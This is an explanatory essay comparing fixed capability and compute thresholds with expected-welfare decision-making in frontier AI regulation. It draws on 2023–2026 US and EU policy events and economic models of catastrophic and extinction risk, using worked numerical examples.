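# Fixed Capability Thresholds versus Expected-Value Decisions in Frontier AI Regulation

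## Fixed limits and expected-value decisions: the basic terms

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments can regulate them in two broad ways. They can set a limit in advance, defined by computing power or by a described ability, and attach a legal consequence to crossing it. Or they can decide each case separately by choosing the option with the highest expected welfare, which is the sum of how good or bad each possible outcome would be for people, weighted by its probability. Defenders of fixed limits doubt that officials can make that calculation reliably for a technology this new. Critics answer that a limit chosen without the calculation is arbitrary and may well do more harm than good.

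One such decision came up in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newly launched models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by blocking everyone. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), officials acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. In a post quoted in Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Outsiders cannot tell what standard the government used, because the process ran "without published criteria", according to De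 Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

Suppose instead that two officials with clear methods had faced a similar model. The first uses a fixed limit. Her rule might forbid the release of any model that can break into well-defended software without human help, until outside testers confirm that its safeguards hold. She has the testers run the model against such software. If it breaks in, the company may not release it until the safeguards pass. She doesn't consider the good that the model might do for hospitals or programmers, or anyone's guess about how many criminals would use it.

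Her colleague who maximises expected welfare has to list the options and put numbers on them. The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that immediate release would bring benefits worth $4 billion and a 0.2% chance of a cyberattack costing $1 trillion. Its expected value is 4 − (0.002 × 1,000) = $2 billion. A month's delay to repair the safeguards would lose $0.5 billion of the benefits but cut the chance of the attack by three quarters, to 0.05%, which gives 3.5 − (0.0005 × 1,000) = $3 billion. Refusing release gives zero. Delay has the highest expected value, so he orders it. If the initial chance of the attack had been ten times smaller, he would have released the model immediately. Cost-benefit analysis, the official procedure of this type, expresses costs and benefits in money and compares the totals.

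A legislature could combine the two methods by running the expected-value calculation once to decide where a limit belongs, then telling officials to apply the limit without recalculating. Objecting to how the legislature chose the limit is therefore different from objecting to officials applying it mechanically. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a related trade-off: compared with broad principles such as "AI systems should be safe", specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

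### What a threshold measures

Even defining "frontier" requires a cutoff. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, but conceded that they could not say where "sufficiently dangerous" begins. Other definitions use relative performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of tests. Relative performance is easier to establish than danger, but a model can drop out of the class in a year without becoming any safer.

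Regulators who want a quantity they can measure have mostly used training compute, the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk". One Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that speed, reaching the EU threshold would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or roughly 1,000 for a year.

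A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided, that triggers a rule when a model reaches it. When Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, three leading companies had published such thresholds, but regulators had not yet used them. That changed on 2 June 2026 with the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

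A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which regulators judge a risk unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has no threshold this complete. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the sponsors of a US draft bill define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes. This definition specifies the severity of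 harm but uses "foreseeable" in place of a probability.

Measures closer to actual harm are harder to take. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but needs a model to test for abilities. Estimating risk also requires knowing who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to a model's error on its training task, from error to ability, and from ability to risk. Most of the field measures ability rather than risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' criteria for acceptable risk are usually capability thresholds, which often leave out the threats and defences around the model.

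### Deep uncertainty, robustness and gradual risk

The 0.2% in the example was made up, and a real official would struggle to replace it with a sound estimate. Aviation engineers can work from historical data and known ways of failing, but advanced AI systems are new and some of the ways they could fail are unknown (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). President Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The two men are not describing quite the same outcome. This is an example of deep uncertainty, in which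 people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes.

One response is to look for robustness. A policy is robust if it does acceptably under many plausible assumptions, rather than best under one. Here are the official's three options again, in billions of dollars, for three guesses about the attack. The delay still cuts the chance of an attack by three quarters.

| Chance of attack after immediate release | Release now | Delay and repair | Refuse |
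|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 3.8 | 3.45 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2% | −16.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

Delay is the best option in only one row, but it never falls more than $1.5 billion short of the best. Immediate release falls $16 billion short in the bottom row, and refusal falls $3.8 billion short in the top one. So an official who has no idea which row is true still has a reason to delay. But that reason depends on the range of guesses. If the table included a row for 20%, delay would lose $46.5 billion there, and refusal would look much safer. Choosing the robust option removes the need to agree on a single probability, but people can still disagree about which probabilities are plausible.

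Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, it would still be difficult to set an exact limit for a gradual risk, meaning one that rises without a natural jump, because lawmakers could always have set the limit slightly higher or lower. No one thinks a model suddenly becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations, but a developer who exceeds a limit set there by 10% gets a slightly different model and a different legal position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) regards this as normal in regulation, since policymakers need discrete thresholds even though most risks vary continuously.

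### Scope, trigger and cap

Lawmakers use thresholds for different purposes. A scope line determines who a law covers. The main duties in the US draft bill, for example, would apply only to developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A trigger starts a duty, such as testing or reporting, without forbidding anything. A cap is a threshold that nobody may cross, like the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of children's products. One number can serve two purposes. The EU's compute figure helps determine which developers the systemic-risk rules cover, and crossing it also starts their duties to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

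The purpose matters because any line will catch some harmless cases (over-inclusion) and miss some harmful ones (under-inclusion), and how much harm these mistakes do depends on what follows from crossing the line. Suppose a compute line catches 20 models, of which one is dangerous. If crossing the line triggers tests at $5 million a model, the 19 false alarms cost $95 million. If it bans release, and each harmless model would have brought the $4 billion of the earlier example, they cost $76 billion. That compute is crude but easy to measure may be a good argument for the tests, but it is far too weak to justify the ban.

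Heim and Koessler make this a general principle, arguing that regulators should attach less costly and less final requirements to cruder measures. They would use compute as an "initial filter" and let closer evaluation determine which safeguards a model needs. EU law allows for this, since a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may still show that it poses no systemic risk. An exemption like this suits a trigger, but adding one to a cap would bring back the case-by-case judgement that the cap was meant to avoid.

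Sparing small firms the paperwork is a sensible reason to base a scope line on revenue or headcount, but it doesn't justify letting a small firm release a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. A cap on training has to use something officials can know before training ends, which rules out tests on the finished model. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a compute threshold for pausing development and would use capability tests to adjust it over time. It does so even though compute is a crude measure, which is why Heim and Koessler would not base final decisions on it.

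Most AI thresholds in force are triggers. One explanation is that regulators who cannot yet estimate the risk well have better grounds for demanding information than for forbidding a product. Another is politics, as in the June 2026 order, which expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. A model that meets the order's classified threshold becomes eligible for up to 30 days of government access, but the developer may decline to give it. This threshold is weaker than a trigger because meeting it starts no duty. The halt to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ten days after the order was a prohibition, but the government had published no threshold for it.

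### What "justified by reasons" means

Defenders of fixed limits often describe a good limit as one justified by reasons, meaning that whoever sets it states the considerations behind it in a form others can contest, without claiming that it maximises anything. A regulator who bars models that can break into well-defended software might argue that an attack using one could close hospitals, and that defenders need some months' warning to repair their systems. A critic can dispute either point with evidence, but the regulator need not prove that this limit produces more welfare than a slightly higher one. Many such limits are guardrails, meaning that the people who set them aim to avoid extreme harm, with drawbacks they judge acceptable, and do not claim to have found the welfare optimum.

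A limit can be fixed and still fail this test. The National Security Agency's threshold may be excellent, but outsiders cannot contest a classified number. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised the month before. De Mooy points out that less secrecy is possible, since US export rules have for decades published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. An expected-value decision can also pass the test if the official publishes the probabilities and values behind it. The appeal to reasons therefore does not by itself favour fixed limits, though it does answer the objection that a limit must be arbitrary unless someone has shown it to be optimal.

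### The dispute since 2023

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for frontier models, with a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting duties above a compute threshold that October, and the EU's AI Act, in force from August 2024, imposed heavier duties above a lower threshold. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk but could choose the measure themselves. Resistance also grew. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs, in September 2024, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order. Anthropic's preview of Mythos reopened the question in Washington. In May 2026 the administration was considering mandatory clearance before release, which Trump's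 economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to the review of new drugs, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, but the June order provided only for voluntary access. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which would be a cap, while the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,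 2026) found it still unclear how they would act on AI.

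## How a regulator would decide by expected welfare

The earlier example supplied the figures for the official who maximised expected welfare. Most of the work in this method is producing those figures by estimating the probability of each outcome, valuing lives and income, and discounting future effects.

### Release, restrict or withhold

Suppose a company has trained a model that might substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and tests so far haven't settled whether it would. The official can let the company release the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers such as hospitals and universities, or withhold it. The figures here are again invented, and are in billions of dollars. General release gains 100 but loses 10,000 if the model proves hazardous. Restricted release gains 60 but loses only 1,000 in that case, because fewer people could misuse the model. Withholding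 it gives 0.

Most of the possible loss consists of deaths, so the regulator needs a dollar value for a life. US agencies routinely use $10 million or more for an average American, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). The figure reflects what people will pay to lower small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. At that rate, the loss of 10,000 (in billions of dollars) represents a million deaths.

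The regulator also has to decide how much less a benefit counts for arriving later. A benefit of $100 billion in 50 years counts as $37 billion today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but as $9 billion at 5%. The choice of rate could change the decision for a model whose main promise is in slow medical research.

If p is the probability that the model is hazardous, the expected values are 100 − 10,000p for release, 60 − 1,000p for restricted release and 0 for withholding.

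| Probability of hazard | Release | Restrict | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 59 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | −900 | −40 | 0 |

Release and restriction are equally good when 100 − 10,000p = 60 − 1,000p, which gives p = 40/9,000, or about 0.44%. Restriction and withholding are equally good when 60 − 1,000p = 0, which gives p = 6%. So the regulator should release the model if p is below 0.44%, restrict it if p is between 0.44% and 6%, and withhold it if p is above 6%.

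With these break-even points, the regulator often doesn't need an exact probability. If his advisers' estimates run from 1% to 5%, restriction is best whichever is right. If they run from 0.2% to 2%, the advisers still need to work out which side of a break-even point the probability falls on. The break-even points also depend on the size of the possible losses. For example, doubling the loss from general release to 20,000 lowers the first point to 0.21%. The break-even points don't help much if nobody can defend even a range of probabilities, or if the possible loss has no upper limit.

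### What US agencies have to do

Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, when President Clinton issued Executive Order 12866. The current instructions, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), come from the White House office that reviews regulations. They tell agencies to compare a proposed rule with its alternatives, including not regulating, and to choose the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. Agencies may describe in words the effects they can't measure. The office reviews any rule it considers significant, for example because the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or raises novel legal or policy issues. A national rule on frontier models would almost certainly qualify. Since April 2025 the procedure has also applied to agencies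 that used to be exempt, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The procedure covers rules and general guidance, so it would probably not cover an instruction to a single company, like the one that halted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also does not bind Congress, which could write a compute threshold into a statute without any such analysis and leave an agency to apply it.

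For a rule that does go through the procedure, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a large cost. Suppose a safety rule reduces by one in a million the chance of an event that would kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $3.4 billion. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Bullock go further. They write that if governments accept that AI may soon bring a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of its going well will be worth the cost. This is too strong, since a one-in-a-million reduction would not justify a rule costing $50 billion, and a bad rule can worsen the odds. But the measures they have in mind, such as reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, are cheap.

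The same procedure can also block a rule. Companies can document what they will spend on compliance and which products they will have to postpone, while the agency has to put a figure on a disaster that has never happened, or describe it in words and hope reviewers give that description enough weight. Presidents can also bias the procedure. An order from Trump's first term required agencies to stay within a budget for regulatory costs and remove two rules for each new one. As Shapiro points out in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, neither requirement took account of benefits. An agency with nothing to repeal could have been unable to issue a rule that saved thousands of lives. However, this is an objection to capping costs rather than to proper cost-benefit analysis, which would have supported the rule.

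### Growth against extinction

Agencies analyse one rule at a time, but several economists have applied the same kind of reasoning to advanced AI as a whole. Their answers differ enormously.

In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The society should keep running it as long as the growth from another year, g, is greater than the expected loss, δ × v, where δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American today, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the society should stop when v reaches 10.

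As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and v doesn't reach 10 until consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the society has accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

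If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the society should stop using AI when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, it should never start. The best policy therefore changes from 40 years of AI to none depending on which of the two risk figures is used, and Jones calls both figures "completely made up".

In a second version, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die annually. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking for different rewards.

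| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate raises it almost sixfold. Longer lives can offset the risk of extinction directly because both are matters of life and death. Whether AI would cure diseases therefore matters far more to this calculation than whether it would make people rich.

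Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. When Jones puts more weight on later generations, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption (again with γ at 2) falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves them, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. These figures assume that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would reject that assumption, and they should accept less risk than the table shows.

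### Spending, adoption and timing

*The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that society cannot make its AI any safer. In his 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth paying to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

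How much to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the welfare of people who are already alive. When Jones varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. Spending isn't worthwhile when it does little to reduce the risk or when the risk is very small, as when the baseline risk is assumed to be 0.1% instead of 1%.

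Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety work removes, and Jones draws the effectiveness of spending at random from almost the whole range between useless and completely effective. His result is therefore good evidence that small risks to everyone can justify large costs, but it doesn't help a regulator tell a useful safety rule from a useless one.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly to adopt a new technology that raises growth in every sector of the economy but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. If a disaster happens, some sectors that adopted the technology can't switch back to the old one. A sector should therefore wait to adopt until its yearly gain from the technology exceeds the chance of disaster that year, multiplied by the chance of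 being unable to switch back and by the loss that would result.

The numerical example starts with a 20% probability that a disaster lies ahead, arriving after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that probability falls to about 8%. If disaster struck, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, suffering damage of between one and five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, a more powerful technology also does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits stretch far into the future. Where the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

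Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, in which case trying the technology in a few sectors would make sense.

Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each in detail. A simpler policy is to let firms use the technology freely where potential damage is below a threshold and forbid it elsewhere until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that at least one such policy, with a fixed threshold chosen by a welfare calculation, improves on leaving firms alone.

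Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours much greater speed. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability, and Bostrom assumes that it could cure ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. The result depends almost entirely on the extra lifespan, and Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist.

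Besides allowing a launch now or never, a regulator could wait while safety improves. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates that if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is eight months. The best wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and there is no reason to wait if it starts at 5%. Discounting later years of life can change the answer. With a 50% risk and no progress on safety, his calculation favours launching immediately if later years count in full, and never launching if they lose 3% of their value annually. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system.

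The short waits depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5% of the world's population, dies each year, so that people have an average of 40 years left. But he also puts the actual number of deaths at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people now alive are still far from old age. A year's delay would therefore mean less than a third of the deaths his model assumes. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade.

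Other critics object to the whole approach. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader complained that the interests of existing people obviously shouldn't be the sole basis for society's decisions. Bostrom replied that governments usually work from a far narrower basis, since they care relatively little even about living people in other countries. That is true of how governments behave, but the complaint was about how they ought to behave. Bostrom himself says that his analysis is not a policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could push development towards less scrupulous companies or states.

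### The case for calculating

An advantage of deciding by expected welfare is that someone who rejects Bostrom's conclusion can look for the assumption responsible, change it and see how the conclusion changes, as with the death rate above. Two people who disagree about whether to release a model may find that they agree about the danger but differ over how much good the model would do, and they can then investigate that question. A regulator who simply calls a risk unacceptable makes the same trade-offs without revealing them.

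The calculation also includes the benefits people forgo while a model is withheld. A regulator using a fixed limit can easily overlook these, because nobody can name the patients an unreleased model would have helped. In the example above, withholding a model with a 0.1% chance of being hazardous forgoes $90 billion of expected welfare. A paper on state AI laws from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this kind of loss its main argument against heavy regulation. It cites forecasts that AI could raise world GDP by 2% to 10% within a few years. If a 5% gain arrived a month late, the world would lose about 0.4% of one year's output.

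But only a rule that held up the entire technology would cause a loss that large. When a regulator delays one model and customers can buy a similar one elsewhere, they lose little, though the delay also prevents little harm. Likewise, the 170,000 daily deaths count against a delay only to the extent that the delayed system would have prevented them. Delaying a coding model by a month would save or lose very few lives through its effect on medicine. The loss from a delay is a serious argument against it once someone has estimated that loss for the specific decision.

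Evidence also changes the decision in a predictable way. For the model with a 1% chance of being hazardous, restriction was best, with an expected value of $50 billion. The official might first order a test that catches nine in ten hazardous models and wrongly flags one in ten safe ones. If the model passes, the probability of hazard falls to 0.11%, and he should release it. If it fails, the probability rises to 8.3%, and he should withhold it. Testing first has an expected value of $79 billion before subtracting the cost of the test, so the test is worthwhile if it costs less than $29 billion, including whatever people lose while they wait for the result. A fixed rule could require the same test, but the expected-value calculation also estimates when further testing would cost more than it could save.

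This approach assumes that the official will act on the result. A company that has announced a launch date, or a minister who has promised to be tough, may prefer not to change position.

### Rights and distribution

Adding up gains and losses ignores who receives them. At a 0.3% probability of hazard, release has an expected value of 70 and restriction 57, even if all the gains go to the company and its customers and all the losses fall on people who never used the model. Those people could reasonably object that it is wrong to risk their lives for someone else's benefit, however large the total.

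The official can account for distribution by giving some people's losses more weight. If he counts every loss double, release falls to 40 and restriction only to 54, so restriction scores higher. US agencies briefly had official guidance of this sort. The version of Circular A-4 that the White House budget office issued in November 2023 recommended distributional weights and a global perspective, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The global perspective would have brought foreign victims of an AI disaster into the sum. The Trump administration rescinded that version in January 2025, according to Lisa Robinson of Harvard.

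However, weights that an official adds to protect the vulnerable may strengthen the case for speed. In Jones's model, poor people are more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because higher consumption would benefit them more. Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worse off generally shortens the best wait before launching superintelligence, since the old and the sick have the least to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

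Giving rights a weight in the calculation only raises the benefit needed to justify violating them, so protecting them takes a different method. The official could first rule out any option that exposes people to more than, say, a 0.1% chance of a disaster with a million deaths unless they have agreed to it, and then maximise expected welfare among the options left. At a 0.3% probability of hazard, this excludes general release and leaves restriction as the best choice. A regulator can therefore respect rights and still use expected welfare to decide among the remaining options. But he has to defend the 0.1% limit separately from the calculation, just as a legislator would have to defend any other fixed limit.

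## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

The break-even points in the release example don't help when nobody can defend a range for p, the probability of hazard, or when the possible loss has no upper limit. *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor, 2021), which criticizes climate models, lists these two problems separately, as deep uncertainty and extreme risk. They need separate treatment because the expected loss may have no finite value even when an official knows every probability exactly.

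### Losses too large to add up

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem. His proof is technical, but an example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises.

Let welfare be −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's. Economists often use formulas like this for people who dislike risk. Welfare is −1 today, −10 if consumption falls to a tenth and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. Suppose the chance of a fall to a tenth is 1%, and each further tenfold fall is a hundred times less likely than the one before. These disasters contribute −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on to expected welfare, for a total of about −0.11. If each further fall is only five times less likely, they contribute −0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and so on. Each term is twice the one before,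 so the sum has no finite value.

The economist William Nordhaus gives the general condition in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Suppose welfare is proportional to −c^(1−α), where c is consumption and α, which is greater than 1, measures aversion to risk. Suppose also that the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k. A low k means a fat tail, in which probabilities fall slowly towards the extremes. Expected welfare is finite only if k + 2 − α > 0. In the example α is 2, so k must be above zero. The value of k is 1 when deeper disasters are a hundred times less likely, and about −0.3 when they are five times less likely.

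Weitzman gave a reason to expect fat tails. Suppose the growth of consumption follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, the probability of extreme falls in consumption shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit of consumption grows, so the expected value of that unit is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate produces a curve whose tails shrink only as a power of the size of the fall, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. If y is the size of the fall on a logarithmic scale, the probability might shrink as 1/y^10 while the value grows as e^(2y). Their product is 0.05 when y is 10, and 23,000 when y is 20. More observations raise the power, so the product starts to grow only at larger falls, but no finite number of observations keeps it from growing without limit.

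However, when y is 10, consumption is at 1/22,000 of today's level, and everyone would have died long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore adds a floor to consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid dying. If survival is worth 100 years' consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level. If survival is worth 1,000 years' consumption, because civilisation is at stake as well as individual lives, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth a hundred times more than at the 1% floor. The exact theorem is that the amount people should give up today for one certain unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value of survival does. That amount is finite for any particular value of survival, but nobody knows which value to use.

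Limited evidence also leaves the probability of extreme outcomes uncertain. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman compares two probability curves for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of warming above 3°C and a 15% chance of warming above 4.5°C. For warming above 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4% and the thin-tailed curve gives 0.00007%. Checking only the middle of the range could not show which curve was right, even though their probabilities for the outcome that matters most differ by a factor of 20,000.

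Nordhaus accepted that extreme events deserve more attention but thought the theorem's conditions were too special to overturn ordinary analysis. Under a welfare function like the one above, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to put an upper bound of about 12°C on the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and a probability curve that stops there produces no infinite expected loss. His most useful objection for a regulator is that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect anyone's decisions, however large the expected loss.

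Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that economists can easily remove the infinity by limiting the losses or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends heavily on where they set the limit or cutoff, and there is little evidence for one place over another. He also doubted that people could wait and correct course later, because about 35% of any extra carbon dioxide remains in the air after a century. He still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis, but to run it with many different assumptions about extremes and admit when the answer changed.

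The release example has the same weakness once it includes a worse disaster. Suppose general release also carries a tiny chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss reduces the expected value of release by $80 billion, most of its $100 billion benefit. A one-in-100,000 chance reduces it by $800 billion. No test available to a regulator could tell these two probabilities apart, so Weitzman's argument is stronger here, even though every number is finite. But Nordhaus's point about policy also applies, since withholding the model removes little of the danger if a rival is about to release a similar one. And if withholding carries its own remote risk of catastrophe, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop, the theorem gives no way to choose between releasing the model and withholding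 it.

### Choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where each outcome has a known probability, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or meaningless. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Many economists doubt that it exists, since people can always be pressed for a best guess. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that it is real and may affect decisions about AI.

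A regulator can use several rules to choose under uncertainty. Under maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the regulator works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here are the net results for the model from the earlier example, in billions of dollars.

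| | Model is safe | Model is hazardous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −9,900 | 9,900 |
| Restrict | 60 | −940 | 940 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Withholding has the least bad worst case and the smallest maximum regret, so both rules favor it. But neither rule depends on how likely the hazard is, so both would lead the regulator to withhold the model even if the chance were one in ten billion.

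Officials usually know more than that. For example, their advisers may disagree about p but all place it between 0.1% and 5%. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation, maxmin expected utility. The regulator calculates each option's expected value for every probability in the range and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Regulators can also apply minimax regret to expected values across the same range.

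| | Expected value if p = 0.1% | Expected value if p = 5% | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 90 | −400 | 410 |
| Restrict | 59 | 10 | 31 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 90 |

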